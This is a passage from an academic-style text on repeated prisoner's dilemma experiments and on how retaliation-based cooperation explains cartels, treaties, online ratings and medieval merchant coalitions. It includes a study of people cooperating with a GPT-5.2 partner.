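Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022) challenge this account in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They reanalysed almost 145,000 decisions by more than 1,900 participants in 12 of the pooled experiments. The table shows how often people cooperated after each outcome of the previous round, with their own move listed first.

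| Last round | First half of session | Second half of session |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| CD | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| DC | 32.2% | 37.6% |
| DD | 6.5% | 3.9% |

In the CD row, where a player had just cooperated and the other had defected, people cooperated again about a third of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the usual strategies, since grim trigger, tit-for-tat and permanent defection all require defection at that point.

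An average of one third could still come from a mixture of people who always cooperate after CD and people who never do. Backhaus and Breitmoser therefore tested individuals who had faced this situation at least five times. In the second half of sessions, only 141 of 448 made choices that differed significantly from tossing a fair coin. The test is weak for people with few observations, because someone with exactly five would have to make the same choice every time to count as different. A player using one of the usual strategies without error would do this, however, so the test would still detect them.

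Backhaus and Breitmoser's preferred model has three types of people. Defectors almost always defect. Strong cooperators and cautious cooperators react to the last round in the same way, cooperating about 90% of the time if both players cooperated, 30% if only one did, and 10% if neither did. They differ mainly in the first round, when strong cooperators usually cooperate and cautious ones are much less likely to. When Backhaus and Breitmoser assigned each participant to the best-fitting strategy, 35% were cautious cooperators, 26% strong cooperators and 21% permanent defectors. Grim trigger or tit-for-tat was the best fit for only 13%.

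They also favoured the usual strategies in the comparison by choosing, for each treatment, the best of 27 models built from non-random strategies. Some of these models allowed people to change strategy between games. A single model with permanent defection and two randomising strategies still fitted better overall after a penalty for its complexity. Letting players remember a second round improved the fit too little to justify the extra complexity.

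Incentives do not easily explain these reactions. In the running game, two players who cooperate with probabilities of 90%, 30% and 10% are in equilibrium when δ is 5/7 (about 0.71), because cooperating and defecting then earn the same against such a partner, whatever happened in the last round. The best reply is to cooperate in every round if δ is higher, and to defect in every round if it is lower. Rational players would therefore need to adjust the probabilities as δ changes. The published version, *Individual strategy choice in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), finds that changes in the game mainly alter how many people are of each type, while the cooperators' reactions after the first round stay largely the same.

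### Why the methods disagree

As the payback strategy showed, estimates depend on which candidate strategies the researcher lists. If the list omits a common strategy, the method assigns players who use that strategy to the closest one listed. Someone who retaliates two times out of three will look like a tit-for-tat player who makes mistakes, unless the list includes a strategy that randomises.

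Elicitation avoids this problem but changes the decision. A participant who writes a plan for twenty games is deciding how to make hundreds of moves at once, which spreads the risk and may favour simple rules. Backhaus and Breitmoser cite an experiment by Romero and Rosokha in which participants could include random choices in their plans, and many did. After CD, people cooperated 35% of the time when they chose each move themselves but 17% of the time under their written plans, so they may intend to be stricter than they turn out to be.

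Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that, once people have played four games, five non-random strategies exactly fit 84% of play in games of more than one round. This does not settle whether people choose randomly. Experienced people cooperate 97% of the time after CC and 4% after DD, so a game that starts with either outcome usually continues the same way, and random choices would appear mainly after CD and DC. The calculation also lets a person use a different strategy in each game, and Backhaus and Breitmoser object that it gives no way to predict which one.

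Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had pairs of people make decisions together and recorded what they said. The strategies the teams discussed differed from those that estimation attributed to them, partly because the teams often improvised. Cooperation spread mainly because some teams cooperated first in the hope that their opponents would follow. If people decide only when a situation arises, writing a plan in advance may force them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and an observer may mistake their improvisation for randomness.

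In *Optimization Incentives, Learning, and Strategy Selection in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Andres, Bao and colleagues (2026) plan an experiment that may help to settle the question. They will compare how well the randomising and non-random models fit people's choices. Payoff differences will be four times as large in some treatments as in others, with g, ℓ and δ unchanged, so mistakes will be more costly but the best choice will be the same. The researchers predict that people will learn the better first move faster, but that their reactions to the previous round will not change.

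The two sides disagree more about randomness than about memory. Both find that when people can see each other's moves, the last round explains most of what they do. When a computer sometimes reversed the moves, more people used strategies based on the previous two or three rounds.

### Playing against a known strategy

When two people fail to cooperate, they may distrust each other or misunderstand the game. Duffy and colleagues ruled out distrust by having people play the running game against a computer and telling them that it used grim trigger. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules, and before each choice the screen showed the computer's move for that round. The best plan against this computer is to cooperate throughout when δ is above 0.5 and defect throughout when it is below.

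| | Students, online | Online workers | Students, in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 149 | 101 |
| Range of δ | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.85 |
| Choices per person | 48 | 48 | 99 |
| Made the best choice every time | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Cooperated in the first round at the lowest δ | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Cooperated in the first round at the highest δ | 76% | 74% | 78% |
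| Cooperated at least once after defecting | 52% | 54% | 60% |

Occasional mistakes do not explain these results, even though perfect play is a demanding standard. If people made a mistake in 2% of their choices, about 38% of them would still get all 48 right. Participants made the best choice only about 58% to 65% of the time, depending on the sample.

Cooperating after having defected is always a mistake against grim trigger. People made this mistake less often with experience, but it never disappeared.

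As participants gained experience, another mistake became more common. Many cooperated at first and then defected in a round they apparently guessed would be the last. This would be the most profitable plan if they knew when the game would end, but the chance of another round is the same however long the game has lasted. In one game with a δ of 0.85, a student cooperated five times and then defected, and the game continued until round 15. The student earned 765 points, compared with 1,125 from cooperating throughout. In the laboratory sample, about 86% of participants earned less than they would have by cooperating in every round of every game.

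Some mistakes made little difference to expected points. At a δ of 0.4, cooperating throughout earns an expected 125 points, only 15 fewer than defecting throughout, and about half the participants cooperated in the first round. But the size of the loss does not explain the whole pattern. The online students chose the best first move more often at a δ of 0.1 than at 0.7, even though the difference in points between cooperating throughout and defecting throughout is larger at 0.7.

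People who did better on a test of reflective thinking earned more, made fewer mistakes and responded more strongly to δ. Among people with lower scores, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more, although patience outside the laboratory does not affect which choice is best.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that most people work out a best reply and follow it throughout a game. They also complicate the study of strategies in games between people, because a player who defects after several rounds of mutual cooperation may be guessing that the round is the last, while researchers would usually count the defection as an error or a change of strategy.

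The experiment is a limited test of what people can eventually learn, because participants played only four games at each δ, and in the pooled data behaviour was still changing between the seventh game and the fifteenth. Playing the four games in a row did not clearly help, since people in the laboratory sample made slightly fewer good choices in the last two than in the first two.

People still respond to incentives, though imperfectly. Cooperation rose steeply with δ in all three samples. Among the online students it rose from 10% to 76%. Duffy and colleagues calculate from the pooled data that cooperation between experienced people would rise from 16% to 63% over the same range. People responded more strongly to δ when they had no doubt about the other player, so distrust probably explains part of the defection between people.

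Evidence also suggests that people cooperate for strategic reasons. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, participants could choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not, and they defected more often when it was the last. Dreber and colleagues asked people why they cooperated, and most said they mainly wanted to earn the most points in the long run. When cooperation was an equilibrium, people who gave more money away in a separate game did not cooperate more. Dal Bó and Fréchette also find no consistent relationship between cooperation and gender, risk aversion or training in economics.

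The evidence therefore supports the theory's account of when cooperation becomes more likely and what people are trying to achieve, but gives less support to its account of how they react from round to round. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) reach a similar conclusion in a review of the experiments.

### When people know the last round

Backward induction predicts defection in every round when players know which round is last, but people often cooperate in early rounds. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combines data from earlier experiments with a new one and finds that people learn to cooperate until a certain round and defect from then on. With more experience, they start defecting in earlier rounds, as backward induction suggests, but the change is slow. Cooperation in the last round falls close to zero.

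The payoffs and the number of rounds also affect how often people cooperate at the start. They should make no difference if everyone expects defection throughout, but they matter to someone who thinks the other player might cooperate for a while. Aoyagi and colleagues found that, in these games, people are too optimistic about their partners in the late rounds. This may help explain why cooperation lasts longer than the theory predicts.

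In a 1993 experiment, Andreoni and Miller came close to testing the idea that a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player can sustain cooperation. Participants knew the probability that their opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat, and they cooperated more when that probability was higher.

### Larger groups

Cooperation in a larger group takes more trust in each player, because one defector is enough to lower every cooperator's payoff. Suppose several people play a version of the running game in which a cooperator gets 75 if all the others cooperate and 15 otherwise, while a defector gets 120 or 30 in the same cases. At a δ of 0.75, cooperating is worthwhile if there is at least a 14% chance that all the others will use grim trigger. If there is only one other player, that player must be at least 14% likely to use it. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 52% likely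 when there are three of them and 81% likely when there are nine.

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, varied the payoffs and the number of players. They found that a belief threshold extended to groups predicts when people succeed in cooperating. The threshold no longer predicted success when the groups had an explicit way to coordinate. This supports the explanation that the threshold reflects people's doubts about each other, since people who can agree on a plan have less reason for doubt.

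### Talking to people and to machines

People cooperate much more when they can communicate. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) found that letting partners chat before a repeated game raised cooperation by 53 percentage points, and letting them chat before every round raised it further. Proposals to cooperate mattered more than any other messages.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested whether people also cooperate with an artificial partner. The 234 participants played seven repeated games with a δ of 0.8. Most knowingly played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model.

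| Partner | Chat | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

One conversation with the model was enough, probably because the model was already so cooperative. It cooperated in the first round of about 90% of games or more in every treatment, and it rarely defected first. People who could not chat could not know this in advance, and they cooperated in the first round only 50% to 65% of the time. The experiment had no treatment in which two people played without chat, so it does not show whether conversation matters more with a machine than with a person.

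The partner's identity seemed to affect people's strategies as well. With chat before every round, the estimated share of tit-for-tat players was 40% when the partner was a person and zero when it was the model. The estimated share of unconditional cooperators was 15% with a person and 40% with the model. These estimates are uncertain because most pairs cooperated throughout, and a tit-for-tat player whose partner never defects looks the same as an unconditional cooperator.

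Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate. When they had threatened to punish a defection and the partner did defect, they carried out the threat only about half the time.

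## Using the model to explain or design real agreements

Anyone who applies the model to a cartel, a treaty or a group of merchants has to estimate the payoffs and the chance of another round, often from incomplete records. Six questions cover most of the information needed for the calculation.

| Question | Why the answer matters | In the running game |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the players? | More players usually make defection more tempting or a defector harder to identify | Two players |
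| What does a defector gain? | The punishment has to take away at least as much | 45 points |
| How soon do the others notice? | The defector keeps gaining until they do | After one round |
| Who can punish, and at what cost? | Punishers may refuse, or agree to call the punishment off | At a δ of 0.8, the victim loses 225 points under grim trigger and gains 45 under one-round penance |
| How likely is the relationship to continue? | Together with patience, this determines δ | Cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.5 |
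| How long do records last? | Players cannot react to what they no longer know | One round is enough for permanent cooperation |

More business between the same parties does not necessarily make cooperation easier to sustain. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a 1990 result by Bernheim and Whinston about firms that compete in several identical markets and see everything that happens in them. A firm that cheats will do so in every market, and its rivals will then punish it in every market. The gain from cheating and the loss from punishment grow in proportion, so the lowest δ that sustains cooperation stays the same.

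### Slow detection and additional firms

If a defection in the running game is detected only after L rounds, the defector collects 120 points in each of those rounds and 30 in every later one, for an average of 120 − 90δᴸ. Under grim trigger, cooperation is then the best choice only if δᴸ is at least 0.5.

| Rounds before the other player notices, L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
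| Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Meeting more often does not solve this problem if detection still takes the same number of months. Shorter rounds raise δ, but they also raise L, and the two effects cancel.

The number of players matters most when firms compete on price. Suppose n firms with equal costs sell the same product and share the monopoly profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost the whole profit for one round, after which competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Collusion pays if a permanent share of 1/n is worth at least as much as the whole profit once, which requires

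δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold for the discount factor δ is 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. If firms take L rounds to notice a price cut, the condition becomes δᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so five firms that take three rounds need a δ of about 0.93.

### Price wars without cheating

George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cutting was the main obstacle to collusion among established firms. Green and Porter (1984) modeled this idea as a repeated game in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. All firms see the market price, which is a noisy signal of output because it can fall due to either overproduction or weak demand.

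The firms restrict output and agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to their one-shot equilibrium output for a fixed period, then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more at first but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the immediate gain from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the higher risk of a price war.

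No firm cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still occur when demand is weak, because if firms ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce. In the best equilibrium of this kind for the firms, they also give up some profit in normal times, which makes overproducing less tempting and allows price wars to be rarer or shorter.

Green and Porter list four conditions for the model to fit an industry. The industry must be stable over time. Output must be the only thing firms choose, so that they cannot divide up the market or single out one offender. Firms must have the same information, except that each also knows its own output. The shared information must be an imperfect guide to what the other firms did. An industry that sells through a few publicly announced contracts fails the last condition, because everyone can see who underbid.

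Green and Porter's model changed how economists interpret a sudden fall in prices followed by a recovery, by showing that a cartel working as intended can produce this pattern. The usual view had been that the cartel had collapsed and then formed again, which suggested that competition was already defeating it and the authorities had little need to intervene. In one of Green and Porter's examples, an industry has a 2.5% chance each week of setting off a ten-week price war. On average, the firms collude for 40 weeks and fight for ten, so they spend a fifth of their time in price wars even though no firm has cheated.

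### The railway cartel

Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railways that carried grain and other freight east from Chicago. It operated legally before the Sherman Act of 1890 and openly set rates and market shares. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the group's prices, and concluded that the railways had switched between collusive and noncooperative behaviour.

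The size of the difference depends on how one identifies the price wars. In *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) report that 203 of the 328 weeks were cooperative according to press reports from the time, 246 according to Porter's statistical model, and 251 according to an official report from 1893. When they repeated Porter's analysis, grain rates were about 44% higher in cooperative weeks using the press reports and about 87% higher using the statistical model. One would expect the model to give a larger gap, because it uses the prices themselves to classify the weeks.

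To explain why the railways switched between cooperation and price wars, Ellison (1994) compared Green and Porter's theory with one by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which cheating is most tempting when demand is high now but about to fall. The results gave some support to Green and Porter. Random changes in demand seemed to set off the wars, but Ellison found little evidence that unusual changes in the railways' market shares did.

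Mariuzzo and Walsh separated surprises from predictable changes by comparing grain prices in New York with the prices that traders had expected. Surprises tended to come before the unstable periods, as Green and Porter's theory predicts. At the same level of current demand, the railways set higher markups when they could expect demand to grow and lower ones when they could expect it to shrink. This is strong evidence for a repeated game, because a railway has more to lose from a price war when demand is about to grow, whereas future demand would make no difference in a one-shot model.

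Other explanations may account for some of the price cuts. Ships on the Great Lakes carried grain more cheaply than the railways, but ice closed the route every winter. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that while the lakes were closed, the number of weeks until they reopened helps explain cuts in the railways' rates. A cartel that lowers its official price because a competitor is about to return is neither breaking down nor punishing anyone. The entry of new railways and unexpected changes in demand also mattered.

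*The JEC Revisited* attributes the railway cartel's breakdowns to the railways' heavy debts. In the same period, a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns. Debt could make a firm less patient because it needs cash to pay its lenders. This explanation still relies on the repeated game, but it predicts that collusion will fail when a member's finances are weak, even without a misleading price signal. The comparison covers only two cartels, which may have differed in many other ways.

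### How cartels end

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to end for reasons other than being broken up by the authorities, such as cheating, disagreement or the entry of new firms. This is the opposite of what we would expect if price wars kept cartels together.

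A third of the cartels had a compensation scheme for members whose sales differed from their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Like penance, compensation moves profit from one member to another instead of destroying it.

These results show that a theory of cartels should not treat price wars as the normal response to every disappointing sale. Many cartels first tried to improve their information, for example by exchanging sales figures or sending them to an independent auditor. The results don't prove that punishment shortens a cartel's life, because cartels with more cheating also have more occasions to punish. If a threat deters all cheating, the records will contain no punishments. The sample also leaves out cartels that the authorities never caught.

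The evidence on patience is mixed. In the international sample, firms close to bankruptcy made collusion less stable, but changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) studied 524 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Among those with identifiable dates, collusion lasted about six years on average. In a smaller sample with financial data, cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

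The direction of this effect fits the theory, but its strength is harder to explain. With five equal price-setting firms and an interest rate of 10% a year, cheating would be profitable only if the others took more than two years to notice. At 5%, they would have to take more than four years. Interest rates alone should therefore matter little to a cartel that detects cheating within a few months. High rates may do more damage by putting some members in financial trouble, or by adding to other risks that already make the cartel's future uncertain.

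The same study examined a policy that made defection more attractive. In 1993, the Department of Justice offered more generous treatment to firms that reported their own cartels. Levenstein and Suslow found no significant effect on breakups, although the policy was associated with fewer new cartels. If firms considered the policy before forming a cartel, those that went ahead may have been the ones least likely to report it.

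Internal records can help to distinguish a price war that punishes cartel members from one that marks the cartel's collapse. In their survey *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) note that studies of many cartels have struggled to tell the two apart. A firm may also start a price war to win a larger share under the next agreement. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein used the documents of an American bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914 to show that patience, information, the ability to design rewards and punishments, and the members' expectations all affected the cartel's success.

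### A cartel that needed less retaliation

*Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition* (2025) and *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (2026) examine how pharmacy chains in Chile began to collude. From January 2007, the chains sold some medicines below cost to attract customers. After new restrictions on advertising, they moved to coordinated high prices over about four months.

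The 2025 study estimates that the restrictions reduced a measure of customers' sensitivity to price from 0.103 to 0.029. For most of the drugs, a chain that cut its price would then have attracted too few extra customers to make up for the lower price, so the high price could last even without a threat of retaliation. An observer who saw only stable high prices might attribute them to the threat of a price war, even though the restrictions had removed most of the incentive to undercut.

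The chains still had to settle on a price, which they did with the drug manufacturers' help. Failed attempts to raise prices were less frequent during the cartel than before or after it. This fits a laboratory experiment by Boczoń and colleagues, in which letting participants write to each other beforehand raised sustained cooperation from below 1% to about 80%. Communication did not produce lasting cooperation when cooperation was not an equilibrium.

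### How many countries can a treaty hold?

Countries that want to limit pollution face a similar problem, since no court can make a country join a treaty or stay in it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) assumes that a treaty's members choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, while every other country does what is best for itself. The treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

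Suppose every country gains 1 from each unit of pollution that any country cuts, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, and each member of a treaty with k members cuts k units. If a member leaves, it cuts only one unit, and each remaining member cuts one unit less.

| Members | Cost a member saves by leaving | Benefit it loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
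| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 |

The treaty can have at most three members. In a world of 100 countries, total cuts would be 100 units without a treaty, 106 with a three-member treaty, and 10,000 with full cooperation. Barrett found that large treaties are possible under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but mainly when cooperation achieves little more than countries would achieve alone.

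When a country leaves the agreement, the remaining members punish it only by adjusting their own pollution cuts to suit themselves. In a repeated game, they could threaten to stop cutting pollution altogether, but they might not want to carry out that threat. *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1999) therefore allows only punishments that the countries would not agree to cancel, and again finds a tight limit on how many countries can cooperate.

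An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose acting costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. After a defection, the offender acts for one round while all the others stop. Each of the others gets 1 during the punishment, compared with n − 2.5 when all n countries act. The treaty works only with exactly three members, because four or more would all rather forgive the offender than carry out the punishment, and fewer than three would do worse by cooperating than if none of them acted.

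*A Climate Agreement with Full Participation* (Froyn and Hovi, 2008) showed that the limit disappears if only some countries punish. In the example, two countries could stop acting for one round while the offender and everyone else continue. Each of the two gets n − 2 instead of n − 2.5, so neither wants to cancel the punishment. The offender gained 1.5 by defecting and loses 2 in the next round, so the punishment deters defection when δ is at least 0.75. These comparisons do not depend on the number of countries. This is a convincing reply to the claim that large treaties must fail, but it assumes that the countries can choose the punishers in advance and that the offender will stay and accept the loss.

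The Kyoto Protocol on climate change illustrates the second difficulty. Under its rules, a country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period. Canada, which was far from meeting its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave the treaty, and so avoided the penalty. The rule resembled penance, but countries had no incentive to accept it rather than leave.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every member state of the United Nations has joined. Barrett regards the trade restrictions as an important reason, because they made staying outside costly. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) offer a different explanation for the early reductions, which they found consistent with countries acting in their own interest without cooperating. High participation alone cannot settle the question, because countries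 also readily stay in a treaty that only requires what they would do anyway. Better evidence would be that countries joined when exclusion from trade became costly, or made deeper cuts than they would have made alone.

### Enforcement when partners change

Many people deal with each partner only once or twice, so a victim may never get a chance to retaliate. Someone else then has to punish the offender. Wolitzky's survey examines how much these third parties need to know.

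One method, called contagion, can sustain cooperation even if people never learn who their partners are. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against every later partner. If players meet at random, the number of defectors at first roughly doubles every round, so a single defection spreads through much of a group of 1,000 in about ten rounds and much of a group of a million in about twenty. Kandori showed in 1992 that contagion can sustain cooperation if players are sufficiently patient. A player who sees the first defection might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread, but later versions solve this by making the punishment milder.

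Sugaya and Wolitzky found that contagion fails if a few people are irrational. If each person has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always defects, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population are close to those of mutual defection in every equilibrium, however patient the others are. A rational person who always defects has the same effect as one more irrational defector. In a large group, one more defector makes little difference to how everyone else behaves, so the rational person can defect almost without consequence.

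Knowing a partner's name is not always enough to sustain cooperation. If every pair meets often, each pair can use grim trigger separately. But if pairs rarely meet, other people have to punish a defector, and each person learns about only one partner per round. In a group of 1,000, learning about everyone would take roughly 1,000 rounds, so punishment may come too late to matter. Seeing the group's average level of cooperation, or the latest moves of a few random members, does not provide enough information either.

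Gossip can provide enough information, because in a single conversation people can share what they know about everyone in the group. Online marketplaces use ratings for the same purpose, but ratings create incentive problems. A seller with a bad record can return under a new name. To deter this, the marketplace has to treat newcomers worse than established members. Buyers may also be afraid to leave honest ratings. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often waited for the buyer's rating and gave a bad rating in return for a bad one. In 2008, eBay switched to a system that rates only sellers.

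The content of a record matters as well as its length. If a record shows that someone defected but not why, a person who defected to punish a cheat looks the same as a cheat. Wolitzky reports that whether cooperation is possible then depends on the details of the game. Records that also show what the other person had done make cooperation possible in a much wider range of games.

Mutual friends can also support an agreement, but only a limited one. Karlan and colleagues (2009) studied loans in two shantytowns in Lima, Peru. Suppose Ana borrows from Carlos, whom she hardly knows, and Beatriz is a friend of both. Ana's friendship with Beatriz is worth 100 to each of them, and Beatriz's friendship with Carlos is worth 40. If Ana doesn't repay, Beatriz loses Carlos's friendship, but Ana could keep Beatriz's by paying her 40 to make up for the loss. The threat of losing Beatriz therefore supports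 a loan of only 40. The survey data agreed with the prediction that the weakest friendship in such a chain largely determines the chain's value.

### Merchants without courts

The best-known historical case of community enforcement is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They often sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could have kept some of the proceeds. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued from the traders' surviving letters that they shared news about agents and collectively refused to hire anyone who had cheated one of them.

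A boycott of cheats would have let merchants pay their agents less. Suppose an agent can steal 100 once, earns 10 a round when unemployed, has a δ of 0.9 and keeps the job as long as he is honest. To keep him honest, a merchant must pay at least 59.5 a round if a cheat has a 50% chance of finding another job each round, but only 19 if nobody will hire a cheat again.

*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) also explains why merchants who had lost nothing to a cheat would join in refusing to hire him. Jobs sometimes end for reasons other than cheating, and an honest agent then benefits from a good reputation. A known cheat has no reputation left to protect, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore prefers an honest agent out of self-interest.

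Greif gives the example of Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom other merchants accused of embezzlement in about 1055. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he had compensated the victim. If this account is right, their punishment was closer to penance than to grim trigger.

*Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) disputes that this and similar cases show a collective boycott. It argues that the merchants used courts and formal partnerships, and did business with people outside the supposed coalition. *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?* (Greif, 2012) replies that the law played only a marginal role in relations between merchants and their agents. *Trade and Institutions in the Medieval Mediterranean* (Goldberg, 2012) describes merchants who relied on both reputation and legal institutions.

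The disagreement is partly about which cases count. Merchants could boycott an agent even where there was a court, and a merchant who stops using a dishonest agent may only be protecting his own money. The strongest evidence for Greif's account would be merchants refusing to hire an agent after hearing that he had cheated someone else, when they had lost nothing themselves and had no other reason to avoid him. The letters contain few detailed disputes, so although the case is convincing about how a reputation system could have worked, it is weaker evidence that reputation was the main reason agents were honest.

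### Finding evidence against the account

An explanation based on retaliation is easy to fit to almost any history of play. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, proved that sufficiently patient players could produce any finite sequence of moves in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The theorem applies if the game meets the full-dimensionality condition described earlier, or if the repeated game has a better and a worse equilibrium for each player. The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions.

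The proof uses one good equilibrium and one bad one. The players follow the chosen sequence and then move to the good equilibrium, but if anyone departs from the sequence, they immediately move to the bad one. For example, player 1 could cooperate for ten rounds while player 2 defects, after which both cooperate forever. Player 1 gets only 15 points in each of the first ten rounds, half the minmax payoff, but the plan is still an equilibrium of the running game when δ is at least 0.87, because the later cooperation makes up for the low early payoffs. Someone who saw only the first ten rounds might think player 1 was foolish or had no choice.

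The usual folk theorems limit the players' average payoffs over an endless game, which nobody can observe. Rasmusen's theorem shows that researchers can infer almost nothing from these limits about any period they could study.

The theorem holds only for sufficiently patient players, so the model can be tested. When δ is below 0.5 in the running game, no equilibrium includes even one round in which both players are certain to cooperate. Each would need a future average of more than 75 points to resist defecting, and they cannot both get that much. Regular cooperation at a δ of 0.3 would therefore be evidence of some other motive, such as altruism, habit or fear of a court. Outside the laboratory, it is difficult to measure δ and the payoffs well enough to be sure that the model rules out cooperation.

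Changes in cooperation are often easier to interpret than its level. Cooperation should become harder to sustain when the relationship is more likely to end, when defection takes longer to detect or when the gain from defecting rises. The railways' response to expected demand and the effect of the advertising restrictions in Chile are both evidence of this kind, although the Chilean case supports the importance of temptation more than that of retaliation. If conditions change and cooperation does not, that is weaker evidence against the theory, because a group whose δ is far above the threshold can become somewhat less patient and still have no reason to stop cooperating.

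A punishment is informative when records show that it followed a defection, and that the punishers knew about the defection and would otherwise have continued to cooperate. A lack of punishments proves little. Green and Porter saw this as a practical problem with earlier theories of collusion, in which a successful threat left no trace in the firms' prices.

A good test changes something that matters for retaliation but not for the rival explanation. Habyarimana and colleagues (2007) ran such a test in Kampala, Uganda, to find out why people are often more generous to members of their own ethnic group. In the experiment, as Wolitzky describes it, participants decided how much money to give to someone else. They were equally generous to everyone when the recipient could not see who was giving, but gave substantially more to members of their own group when the recipient could see them. Greater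 affection for the group should have produced a difference in both cases, while fear of later sanctions explains why it appeared only when the giver was visible.
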